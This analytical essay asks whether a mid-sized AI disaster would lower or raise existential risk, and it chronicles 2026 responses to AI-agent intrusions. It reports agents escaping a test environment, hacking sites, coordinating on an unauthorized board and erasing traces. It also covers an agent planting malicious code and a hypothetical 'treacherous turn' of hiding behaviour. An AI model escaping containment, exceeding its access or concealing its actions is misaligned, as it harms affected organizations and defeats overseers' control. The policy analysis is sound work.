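# Would a mid-sized AI disaster lower or raise the risk of an AI existential catastrophe?

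## What counts as a mid-sized AI disaster, and what is in dispute

A mid-sized AI disaster is an event in which AI plays a material part in killing many people or causing very large damage, but from which civilization can recover. People who study the long-term dangers of AI disagree about whether such an event would make an existential catastrophe more or less likely. Some expect it to frighten governments into imposing strict rules, pausing development and spending seriously on safety research. Others expect great powers to blame each other, governments to try to take control of AI companies, and development to speed up everywhere.

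The first expectation is common enough that people plan around it. The 2026 essay *Warning shots* describes a widespread belief that governments will do nothing about society-wide AI risk until something like Chernobyl or 9/11 happens, and its author has met many people who hope for such a disaster. But someone can think a disaster would make humanity safer in the long run without hoping for one, and can still work hard to prevent it because it would kill people.

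### Existential risk

An existential catastrophe is far worse than a mid-sized disaster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, defined an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, an article that compares these definitions, criticizes the frequent use of "existential risk" to mean the catastrophe itself or only extinction.

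Extinction is the clearest example of an existential catastrophe, but the two concepts differ. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers equating them and rejects the idea, partly because humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord described existential catastrophes that humanity survives. In one, civilization collapses and ruins the environment so badly that the survivors remain foragers forever. In another, a totalitarian regime takes over the whole world and nobody can ever escape its rule.

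This breadth matters because a severe response to a disaster could itself lead to an existential catastrophe. A government that used a disaster to justify seizing the most capable AI systems, and kept the resulting power permanently, could bring one about even if the systems always obeyed. Ord also counts an irrevocable abandonment of further technological progress. A ten-year pause in AI development would not qualify, but a ban that no later generation could lift might come close.

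### Frontier AI, misuse and loss of control

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. Because those systems change over time, lawmakers need a fixed definition. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, uses computing power. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 calculations, according to the copy in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change that definition.

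AI systems can do large-scale harm in two main ways. The first is misuse, in which people use an AI system as a tool to do harm. For example, a small group with little training in biology could get expert help from a chatbot, make a dangerous virus and release it. Misuse on a smaller scale has already happened. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 analysis, cites a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in which the intruders used AI coding agents (programs that carry out long computer tasks by themselves) to exploit weaknesses and take large amounts of private data.

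Loss of control is harm done by an AI system that acts against the intentions of those responsible for it. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, offer a framework for spotting and limiting it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with them, defines it as models departing from their authorized limits so far that a human operator can no longer prevent or contain the result. An essay on the EA Forum, *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, describes a scenario in which an AI system running the machines in intensive-care wards calculates that the patients' deaths would minimize cost and suffering, and several thousand people die without anyone having ordered or wanted it. The intrusions by AI agents in the summer of 2026 belong to this type but did far less harm. In one, according to the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI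 are blinking again* (2026), an Anthropic agent tried to plant malicious code in open-source software.

A disaster can involve both misuse and loss of control. Suppose a criminal uses an AI agent to attack one company's network, and the agent goes on to shut down a region's water supply, which the criminal neither wanted nor knew how to stop. The attack begins as misuse and becomes a loss of control. SB 53 covers such a case without classifying it as either, because one of its categories is a model acting with no meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

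### How large is "mid-sized"?

Published thresholds give a lower bound and an approximate upper bound for a mid-sized AI disaster. The lower bound comes from California's SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The casualty threshold is a legislative choice and has already changed. It was 100 people in an earlier version of the bill, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, and 50 in the Assembly's September 2025 analysis.

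Two of the law's limits suit California's purposes better than this report's question. SB 53 excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so it would not cover an AI failure in a lawful military operation, however many people died. It also applies only to frontier models, although the legislators acknowledged in their findings that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risk in future. Either kind of event could shock the public and governments as much as one the law covers, so both count as AI disasters here. The law's requirement that the model "materially contribute" to the harm does apply here, so a terrorist attack would not count just because the attacker used a chatbot to correct his spelling.

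The upper end can be taken from the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise that ran from June to October 2022. Its organizers defined a "catastrophe" as an event that kills more than 10% of the population within five years, or more than 800 million people today. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the results, questions whether anything in recorded history would clearly qualify. The 1918 influenza killed an estimated 3 to 6% of humanity, according to an encyclopedia entry hosted by the Swiss university EPFL. The Black Death killed perhaps 10%, but over more than five years. COVID-19 killed less than 0.5%, based on the estimate of 15 to 35 million excess deaths in *Warning shots for AI existential risk*.

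*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the forecasters' median estimates of the risk from all causes by 2100. Experts in the relevant fields put catastrophe at 20% and human extinction at 6%. "Superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, put them at 9% and 1%. Subtracting one median from another gives only a rough figure, but both groups evidently thought that most catastrophes of this size would leave survivors.

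The range from 50 people to 800 million spans a factor of sixteen million, so the events in it probably don't all push later risk in the same direction. Most of the argument concerns events that kill thousands, as in the hospital example, or millions, as in an engineered pandemic. Near the top of the range, the condition that civilization can recover begins to matter. A disaster that large may do lasting damage to the institutions that would have to respond to it, and *Warning shots for AI existential risk* raises the possibility of a pandemic so severe that it takes up all of governments' attention while AI development continues at nearly the same pace as before.

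### Warning shots and risk factors

Much of this debate uses the term "warning shot". The EA Forum's *Warning shot*, a reference entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines it as "a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk by increasing concern about future catastrophes". A warning shot therefore lowers existential risk by definition, which makes the term confusing when the question is whether a disaster would lower that risk. Earlier wordings in the entry's revision history make the inference more explicit, saying that the catastrophe raises awareness and concern "and thus" lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe. The whole dispute is over whether the greater concern would lower that probability.

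The same entry uses a broader term, "warning sign", for anything that raises concern about an existential risk, including a persuasive book. A "fire alarm" is a warning sign that gives people common knowledge of the danger, so that each person knows the others know. According to the entry, people use all of these terms interchangeably.

The writer Gwern, quoted in a comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, also finds the idea of a warning shot circular. He defines a warning shot as a case in which nothing bad happened, because if people had died, everyone would call it a disaster. Whether a harmless failure counts as a warning then depends on the observer, since one person may see a narrow escape and another a minor bug that the company has already fixed. Gwern objects that people who promise to worry once a warning shot arrives have promised only to be convinced by whatever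 convinces them. The Forum's definition requires a global catastrophe and Gwern's excludes serious harm, so the event that killed several thousand hospital patients fits neither very well.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* avoids most of the trouble with defining a warning shot by separating whether one occurs from whether it succeeds, meaning that effective action follows. Its conditions for success include that people attribute the event to AI, rightly or wrongly, and that they turn against further AI development as a result, instead of wanting more of it. People could therefore notice a warning and then misuse it. In the neutral sense, a warning shot is a harmful or alarming event that makes people take a later, larger danger more seriously, whether or not that danger then shrinks.

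Ord calls something an existential risk factor if it raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, whether or not it is one itself. His main example is war between great powers. In the conversation with Fitch, he guessed that perhaps a tenth of the existential risk of the coming century would disappear if such a war could be ruled out. The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* uses "security factor" for something that lowers the probability. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) applies the idea of a risk factor to AI systems far less capable than any that could itself end civilization. In these terms, the question is whether a mid-sized AI disaster would be a risk factor or a security factor.

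### The two forecasts

The hopeful forecast starts from the idea that societies usually learn from their mistakes. Ord told Fitch that mistakes build the collective will for large changes because people can see how bad things have become. Nobody gets a second try after an existential catastrophe, but after a mid-sized disaster people would have a chance to learn while there was still time to act. The harm AI has done so far looks slight beside the harm some researchers fear, which helps explain why so many people are waiting for more evidence. Thousands of deaths would narrow that gap, and legislators who had lacked a majority for strict rules or a halt might suddenly have one. Engineers would also have a real failure to study, as air-crash investigators do, and one commenter on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* thinks this would matter more than any surge of political will.

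Pessimists can accept that a disaster would frighten people and still doubt that the fear would reduce existential risk. After an engineered pandemic, governments would want AI to design drugs and detect the next outbreak. After a hostile state's AI-assisted attack on a power grid, the public would be angry at that state, and better AI at home would seem the natural remedy. Fear also justifies emergency powers, which can put the most capable systems in very few hands. Lawmakers might also learn the wrong lesson, banning AI in intensive care but leaving the training of the next frontier model unchanged. *An Anthology of Global Risk* uses the term "response risk" for the chance that a response to a danger does net harm. The book directs this criticism at scholars of existential risk themselves.

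Both camps compare a mid-sized AI disaster to COVID-19. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord calls the pandemic a warning shot because it made civilization-wide upheaval believable again. Yet unity against the common threat lasted only a few months, and spending on defence against future pandemics was weak in Britain and weaker in the United States. Debate over whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory became entangled in a culture war and in mistrust between two great powers, while research that makes pathogens more dangerous continued much as before. This counts against the simplest optimistic view, that enough deaths will lead to good policy without further effort. It doesn't quite support the pessimists either, because a disaster that people fail to learn from may leave later risk roughly unchanged, a possibility both camps tend to overlook.

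A disaster's effect also depends on what would have happened without it. *Warning shots* argues that governments can act in advance, as they did when they grasped the power of nuclear weapons before seeing one explode, because politicians' own lives are at stake. If that is right, a disaster would help less than the hopeful forecast implies. But the argument works only if politicians believe their lives are at stake, and much of a disaster's effect might be to convince them of this. A disaster may also just reveal that AI was already more dangerous than people had thought, without changing the danger.

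Both forecasts follow the same chain. An event happens, the public and officials decide who or what to blame, governments and companies respond, and the response makes an existential catastrophe more or less likely. The response can depend on who or what is blamed, even when the number of deaths is the same. Suppose a two-week regional blackout kills several thousand people. If investigators blame a rival state's hackers, the government will probably increase its military AI budget, but if they blame an AI agent that went beyond its instructions, the government may inspect the developer.

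## Separating what a disaster causes from what it reveals

A government that answered a deadly blackout by inspecting AI developers would leave behind a different level of existential risk from one that answered it by arming against a rival. Since nobody knows beforehand which response would follow, an overall answer has to weigh each possible response by its probability. It also has to include any lasting damage to society's ability to cope with later dangers:

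Risk after the disaster = sum over all responses of (probability of the response × risk that follows it) + lasting damage

The disaster's causal effect is this total minus what the risk would have been if the disaster had not happened. If the result is positive, the disaster has made an existential catastrophe more likely.

*Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (poppinfresh, 2022) applies this kind of accounting to war. It assigns probabilities to the steps of several pathways from a great-power war to an existential catastrophe, including one in which civilization survives the war but is weaker when the next disaster arrives. The result was a 1 to 2% chance of an existential disaster from such a war before 2100, with a warning that some of the inputs could change by a factor of ten after more research.

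### Adding up the responses

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the existential risk without a disaster is 10%, and that a disaster could lead to any of four responses. Governments might impose effective restraint, such as an enforced pause, which halves the risk. They might adopt a narrow fix that stops the visible failure from recurring but leaves the risk unchanged. Countries might start racing each other to develop AI. Or a few people might gain control of the most capable systems, which adds a danger of permanent tyranny.

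| Response | Probability | Risk that follows | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective restraint | 25% | 5% | 1.25 points |
| Narrow fix | 40% | 10% | 4 points |
| Racing | 25% | 15% | 3.75 points |
| Concentrated control | 10% | 12% | 1.2 points |
| Total | 100% | | 10.2% |

If the disaster does no lasting damage, it raises the risk by 0.2 percentage points. The benefit of restraint and the harm of racing cancel out, so the whole increase comes from concentrated control, the least likely response.

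A small change in the guesses reverses the answer. Moving one percentage point of probability from the narrow fix to restraint lowers the total risk by 0.05 points. The total falls back to 10% when restraint reaches 29%, and above that the disaster lowers existential risk. Moving probability from racing to restraint lowers the total twice as fast, so two points are enough to break even. Cutting the risk that follows racing from 15% to 14% would also reverse the answer.

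Nobody can estimate such quantities to within a percentage point. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes that objection to single estimates of the risk from AI, and this calculation needs several. I wouldn't rely on a total of 10.2% even if experts had supplied the inputs. The calculation is still useful for finding where people disagree. Two people may find that they agree about how dangerous a race would be and differ only over whether legislators would pass anything better than a narrow fix.

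A society recovering from a mid-sized disaster could still spend decades with weaker courts and a public that no longer believes official warnings. This lasting damage is easy to leave out because civilization can recover from the disaster. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that such damage could accumulate into an existential catastrophe. Under her "accumulative" hypothesis, a series of smaller AI disruptions gradually weakens political and economic systems until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse.

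In the invented example, one percentage point of lasting damage would raise the total to 11.2%. Restraint would then have to reach 49%, with the increase coming from the narrow fix, before the disaster did any good. History gives some reason to expect less lasting damage than this from most disasters. poppinfresh points out that recoveries after wars have been surprisingly quick, and that the two world wars leave no noticeable mark on a graph of world population. However, population is a crude measure of whether institutions work, and a disaster that killed hundreds of millions would be larger than either war. For an event that killed a few thousand people, I expect the responses to matter much more than the direct damage.

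The risk without the disaster is also hard to estimate, because governments might act anyway. Nobody can check the comparison afterwards either, since only one of the two cases will happen. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes conditions that forecasters can observe from counterfactual ones that they can't. The paper also models forecasts that affect the events they are about. That could happen here if officials trusted a forecast that a disaster would bring reform, and so put off reform until one occurred.

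### What people learn from the disaster

People would also learn from a disaster that AI had been more dangerous than they thought. Their estimates of existential risk could then rise even if the disaster itself had lowered the risk.

Statisticians face the same problem when they try to infer causes from correlations. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the blogger Dynomight, gives the example of vitamin D. People with high levels of it are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they also tend to be richer and thinner and to smoke less. Randomized trials suggest that taking the vitamin might slightly reduce the risk of death. P(A|B) is the probability of A once someone has observed B, and P(A|do(B)) is the probability of A if someone makes B happen. A common cause of A and B can make the two very different. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives a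 hypothetical example in which a nuclear attack on the United States looks more likely if Hillary Clinton wins an election, only because both events depend on whether Kim Jong-Un is still in power.

With AI disasters, the common cause is how dangerous AI already is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that we live in one of two worlds and consider them equally likely. In the safer world, the existential risk is 2% and the chance of a mid-sized disaster is 5%. In the dangerous world, both are 30%. Suppose also that people respond well to a disaster in either world, which cuts the existential risk by a third, to 1.3% in the safer world and 20% in the dangerous one.

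Disasters are six times as common in the dangerous world, so a forecaster who sees one will put the odds that she is in that world at six to one. Her estimate of existential risk, allowing for the good response, is then six-sevenths of 20% plus one-seventh of 1.3%, or 17.3%. If no disaster occurs, the probability of the dangerous world falls to about 42%, and her estimate is 13.9%. Her estimate is therefore higher after a disaster, even though the disaster lowered the risk in both worlds.

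To find the causal effect, we have to keep the two worlds equally likely and change only whether the disaster happens:

| | With a disaster | Without a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster's estimate after seeing what happened | 17.3% | 13.9% |
| Average risk with the two worlds kept equally likely | 10.7% | 16% |

The bad news from the disaster raises her estimate enough to hide a substantial benefit from the response. If people had not responded at all, her estimate after the disaster would have been 26%. For her estimate to be lower after a disaster than without one, the response would have to cut the risk by about 47%, not just by a third.

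*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts put the risk of extinction higher after one kind of warning shot than without it. In a comment on the paper, Will Aldred accepted that a warning shot probably implies more dangerous AI, but thought it might also galvanize policymakers and the public enough to reduce the risk overall. He found it far from obvious which effect would be larger. When forecasters are asked how their estimate would change if a disaster happened, their answers combine what it would reveal about AI with what it would cause, so a high number doesn't show that they expect a bad response.

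Aldred added that the most dangerous AI systems may be good at avoiding any behaviour that would alarm people until they are powerful enough to succeed (the "treacherous turn"). If so, disasters might be rarer in the dangerous world. If the chance of a disaster there were 2% instead of 30%, seeing one would be mildly reassuring. Even if nobody responded to it, the forecaster's estimate would be 10%, compared with 16.2% if no disaster had happened. A long period without a disaster would be weak evidence of danger.

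I doubt this reversal would apply to most disasters, because many of them wouldn't involve an AI system with anything to hide. If a terrorist makes a virus with a chatbot's help, we learn that the safeguards were poor and that the chatbot was good enough at biology to help. We learn much less about whether a more capable system would turn against its developers. People may also disagree about the lesson. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, imagines AI companies responding to such an attack by saying the real danger was always AI in the wrong hands.

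Preventing a disaster can still be a good idea, even though the average risk in the example with two worlds is lower when one happens. That comparison holds the danger of AI constant, as if the disaster had been avoided by luck, whereas people usually prevent disasters by making systems safer or by keeping them away from dangerous uses. If that work turned the dangerous world into the safer one, the existential risk there would fall from 30% to 2%, a much larger reduction than the one-third achieved by responding well to thousands of deaths.

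The responses in the accounting formula, like the disaster itself, can reveal risk that already existed as well as change it. Dynomight considers a forecast of nuclear war if Donald Trump orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine. The order might cause a war, but it would also suggest that he was in a mood to take other risks. Similarly, a government that started racing after an AI disaster was probably belligerent already, so some of the later danger would have existed anyway. The economist Robin Hanson has made a related point about decision-makers who know things that forecasters don't. A government might halt AI development because its intelligence agency had secretly found something terrible. Risk would then be high when governments chose a halt, even if the halt was reducing it. The 5% for restraint in the first example therefore has to be the level of risk that restraint would lead to, not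 the level we'd expect on learning that a government had chosen it.

### Are large shocks bad on average?

No list of responses to a disaster will be complete. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argues that the effects nobody foresees will tend to be bad. He thinks a good outcome requires many things to be right at once, including which developer leads the field and what the regulations target, and that each of these can be wrong in many more ways than it can be right. A large, unpredictable change is therefore more likely to spoil something that is right than to fix something that is wrong.

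A toy model shows when this works. Suppose there are ten settings, each with ten possible values, only one of which is right. Nine settings are right today. A shock picks one setting at random and gives it a random value. This has an 81% chance of spoiling a right setting and a 1% chance of fixing the wrong one. People then get one attempt to correct each wrong setting, and they succeed only if all ten end up right. If each attempt has a 50% chance of working, the shock lowers the chance of success from 50% to about 30%.

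Now suppose people are so bad at correcting settings that each attempt works only 1% of the time. The shock then raises the chance of success from 1% to about 1.2%. So Bensinger's claim can fail, but only when the current path is already so bad that a shock can do little further damage. In this model, the shock helps only if the chance of success without it is below about 1.2%. If two settings are wrong at the start, that threshold drops to less than 0.1%.

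Bensinger himself has been pessimistic enough for the exception to matter. He once imagined that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) would arrive in 2050 with a 1% chance of things going well. He guessed that adding a warning shot in 2023 would have an 85% chance of no major effect, a 12% chance of making the situation a lot worse and a 3% chance of making it a lot better. His conclusion that a major effect would probably be harmful follows from those numbers, but the average effect could still be beneficial. A 1% chance of success can fall by at most one percentage point, so the rare improvements outweigh the losses on average if "a lot better" means a chance above 5%.

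He might reply that "a lot better" means something like 2%, since he expects even a helpful warning shot to only nudge a world that was almost on track. He also grants that people in a desperate enough position may have to gamble, but denies that this is a reason to expect a good response. That exception doesn't apply to someone who puts existential risk at 10%, because the risk can then fall by at most ten percentage points but rise by as many as ninety.

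I think "random" is the weaker part of the argument. Bensinger claims only that disasters' large effects may go in unexpected directions, not that disasters are literally random. But people can respond in ways nobody predicted and still focus on roughly the right problem, because they have just seen something fail. In the toy model, suppose an inquiry leads people to the one wrong setting and they guess a new value for it at random. The other nine stay as they were, and when later attempts work half the time, the chance of success rises from 50% to 55%. Bensinger doubts that an inquiry would find the wrong setting. He thinks people who misunderstand AI before a disaster will mostly still misunderstand it afterwards, and will be more frightened. He thought the scenario most likely to help was an accident decades before general AI arrives.

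Much also depends on whether people can undo their mistakes. If a frightened legislature passes ten bad laws and one good one, a later legislature can repeal the bad ones, and the shock may prove useful. Bensinger worries that hasty laws and habits would stick, and some probably would. But legislators can at least try to repeal a bad law, whereas they might have no way to take power back from a small group that used the emergency to seize the most capable AI systems.

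## The 2026 intrusions by AI agents and the response to them

The closest thing to a real test of the hopeful and pessimistic forecasts began in July 2026, when AI agents built by OpenAI broke into another company's computer systems. The episode was far smaller than a mid-sized disaster and caused no known deaths. But companies and politicians responded, and about five months of their responses are now on record.

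OpenAI was evaluating the agents when they escaped their test environment, connected to the internet and entered Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Hundreds of agents took part. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board and tried to erase the traces of their actions, according to Carson's *The people building the most powerful AI* (2026). Carson heads a group that campaigns for AI regulation, but he was summarizing detailed reports by OpenAI and by METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety.

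Anthropic reported a similar scare, and OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into other websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That number shows how widespread the activity was but not how much harm it did, and some of the incidents may have been trivial.

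The responses ranged from public statements to binding rules. Most of the dates below come from WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Response | Kind | Source |
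|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | House members introduce the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act | Bills | WLRN |
| 3 September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence | Bill | WLRN |
| 8 September | The researcher Jacob Coxon quits the industry with a public warning | Words | The Straits Times |
| 9 September | Two House members announce the Stop Rogue AI Act | Bill | WLRN |
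| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for slower development | Words | The Straits Times |
| 14 September | President Trump rejects new guardrails | Words | The Straits Times |
| September | The US and China agree to set up a channel for AI incidents | Promise between governments | The Straits Times |
| 29 September | Six companies sign an accord with the White House | Voluntary commitment | Crowell & Moring |
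| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training its most advanced models after a pause | Voluntary step ends | The Straits Times |
| 4 October | Trump announces a Super Intelligence Force | Official study | Crowell & Moring |
| October | California enacts laws on validating AI auditors | Binding state law | Crowell & Moring |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress | Election | Lau and colleagues |
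| 16 November | The Commerce Department restricts Chinese developers' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres | Binding federal rule | Lau and colleagues |

Congress had still not agreed on a law for AI developers by 4 December. That day, WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* found no clear consensus even on which ideas a final bill should contain.

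### What set off the alarm

The first two bills appeared in the same month as the break-in, but work on at least one of them, the Frontier Act, probably began earlier. That bill would create a new government post and a licensing system for auditors, and legislators rarely draft such provisions in a few days. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) even dates its introduction to June, although WLRN, which cites the congressional record, gives 23 July.

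Most of Congress did not react until September. On 8 September Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build systems that improve themselves. His post "kicked off the frenzy", according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), and within three days dozens of members had called for urgent action. Some of them then turned their attention back to the July break-in. On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI that his subcommittee was investigating the company, and Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to it for information, according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (Hindustan Times). The sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act cited the break-in the same day.

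Coxon's resignation alarmed politicians more than a cyberattack by hundreds of AI agents had. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in the Hindustan Times, thought that most politicians were hearing from an AI researcher for the first time. Coxon's message was also much easier to understand than the technical reports. He wrote that the people developing AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. He had given up his equity in Anthropic to say so, and several people who still worked there publicly agreed with him. Amodei published his essay four days later, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI endorsed it within hours.

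Congress may have been less indifferent to the break-in than its two-month delay suggests. Members were in recess until 14 September, and OpenAI and the outside evaluators published their detailed reports only in August. But the recess can't fully explain the delay, because members were also away when they responded to Coxon.

We also can't treat the break-in and the warnings as separate causes. According to Carson, Amodei gave the break-in as one of his reasons for wanting the industry to slow down. So the break-in may have had its effect mainly by alarming people inside the companies, who then alarmed Congress. Nobody knows whether Coxon would have had the same audience if OpenAI's agents had stayed in their test environment.

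A person's warning is easier to dismiss than a physical event because opponents can question the person's motives. Senator Ted Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks shared posts asking whether Coxon was coordinating with nonprofits that fund liberal causes, and an advocate for Trump's AI agenda called the warnings "naked political activism". Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Some sceptics were Democrats. One senior committee member told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Yet Cruz had also called the situation "scary stuff" on television that week, so his suspicion of Coxon didn't stop him from taking the warning seriously. After an incident that killed people, critics would find it harder to dismiss the whole alarm as a campaign, though they could still dispute what had caused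 the deaths.

### What the companies did

The executives' statements committed them to little. Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further by promising to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to their companies. Carson welcomed the promise but thought oversight shouldn't depend on it. When METR and Redwood studied the July break-in, OpenAI decided whether and when they could investigate and what they could examine.

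OpenAI gave up more in September, when it paused training of its most capable models after one of its research models gained limited access to the internet. The company blocked its training systems from accessing the internet, had teams of agents look for ways out, and fixed the weaknesses they found. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

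The pause is good evidence that a leading developer can halt its most important work at short notice, without a law and without waiting for its rivals, but poor evidence that companies will restrain themselves for long. OpenAI decided for itself when the danger had passed, and it announced the resumption on 23 October, three weeks after the event. The day before, METR and Redwood had reported several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. And OpenAI had paused to repair its containment, whereas Amodei was asking for slower progress so that safety work in general could catch up.

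A slowdown by the whole industry also faces a legal obstacle, because antitrust law normally prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit output. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring. The executives who endorsed Amodei's essay may therefore need Congress to permit a joint slowdown, even if they all sincerely want one.

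### What Congress proposed

The four best-known bills differ a great deal in ambition. The Frontier Act would require audits and risk assessments that depend on a developer's revenue and resources. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that refused would face civil or criminal penalties. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would let the homeland security secretary order them to do so after certain catastrophic incidents. The narrower Stop Rogue AI Act would ask the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines for tracking AI agents and checking who built them.

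Sanders and Casar introduced a much stricter bill in both houses later in September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Its definition of superintelligence includes systems that can match human cognitive performance, as well as those that could dominate humans. Congress has passed none of these bills so far, and even if alarm led it to pass one, that would not show how much the law would reduce existential risk.

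Congress had very little time to act. On 9 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the "AI policy window is open, for now". A policy window is a short period when an event makes it possible to pass laws that couldn't have passed before. A week later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) called the window for action before the midterm elections "essentially shut". The House had met for its last four days before a six-week break. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. By 29 September the bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled too, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) said it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before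 the election.

The congressional calendar mattered less than the views of the people who controlled it. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, opposed an emergency session, arguing that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". He wanted lawmakers to meet the companies' executives and to treat AI much as they had treated earlier technologies. Anna Paulina Luna, another Republican, was calling for a special session on AI at the time, so the disagreement wasn't simply between Republicans and Democrats.

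Johnson's argument holds only if new rules would slow American companies so much that they lose their lead, and if a Chinese lead would be more dangerous than whatever the rules prevented. The first assumption is plausible for the pause Sanders wants, but much less so for a duty to report incidents. The second may well be right if the main danger is a hostile state's use of AI. But if an American company loses control of its own system, its lead over China won't protect anyone, and the July break-in was a small failure of this kind. Johnson could reply that a hurried law might do nothing about such failures either, but that is a better argument for drafting the law carefully than for passing no law.

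Voters then changed the balance of power in Congress, where Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in an NBC exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

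The election is weak evidence of what voters thought about AI agents. Nazzaro and Frazin found that voters worried more about the economy, fuel costs, corruption and the state of democracy, and much of the anger about data centres concerned energy prices and jobs. Opposition to data centres was partly connected with wider fears about AI. Most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and those voters were the ones who opposed having a data centre nearby, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But voters could hold both opinions without having heard of the Hugging Face intrusion.

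The new Democratic majority won't be able to legislate alone. Its 56 senators are four short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate on a bill, and 11 short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. Even so, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of the Frontier Act, may go ahead without Jay Obernolte, its Republican co-author. Lau and colleagues report that her revised version would require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build their successors, and would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Some incoming committee leaders were also lobbying against a special House committee on AI because it would take over part of their work.

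### The White House, the states and China

Trump was dismissive at first, writing on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and calling the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

The one-page accord commits the companies to four layers of control. They must monitor their models during training and deployment, including for attempts to hack or to gain unintended access to other systems. An internal team must check that the monitoring works and fix any faults. An outside auditor must then assess it, and an independent committee of the board must receive the reports. Nobody can enforce any of this, and the signatories accepted only that it might make sense "over time" to turn the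 commitments into law. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* reports that the companies agreed in early December to have the internal team and the auditor in place by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027.

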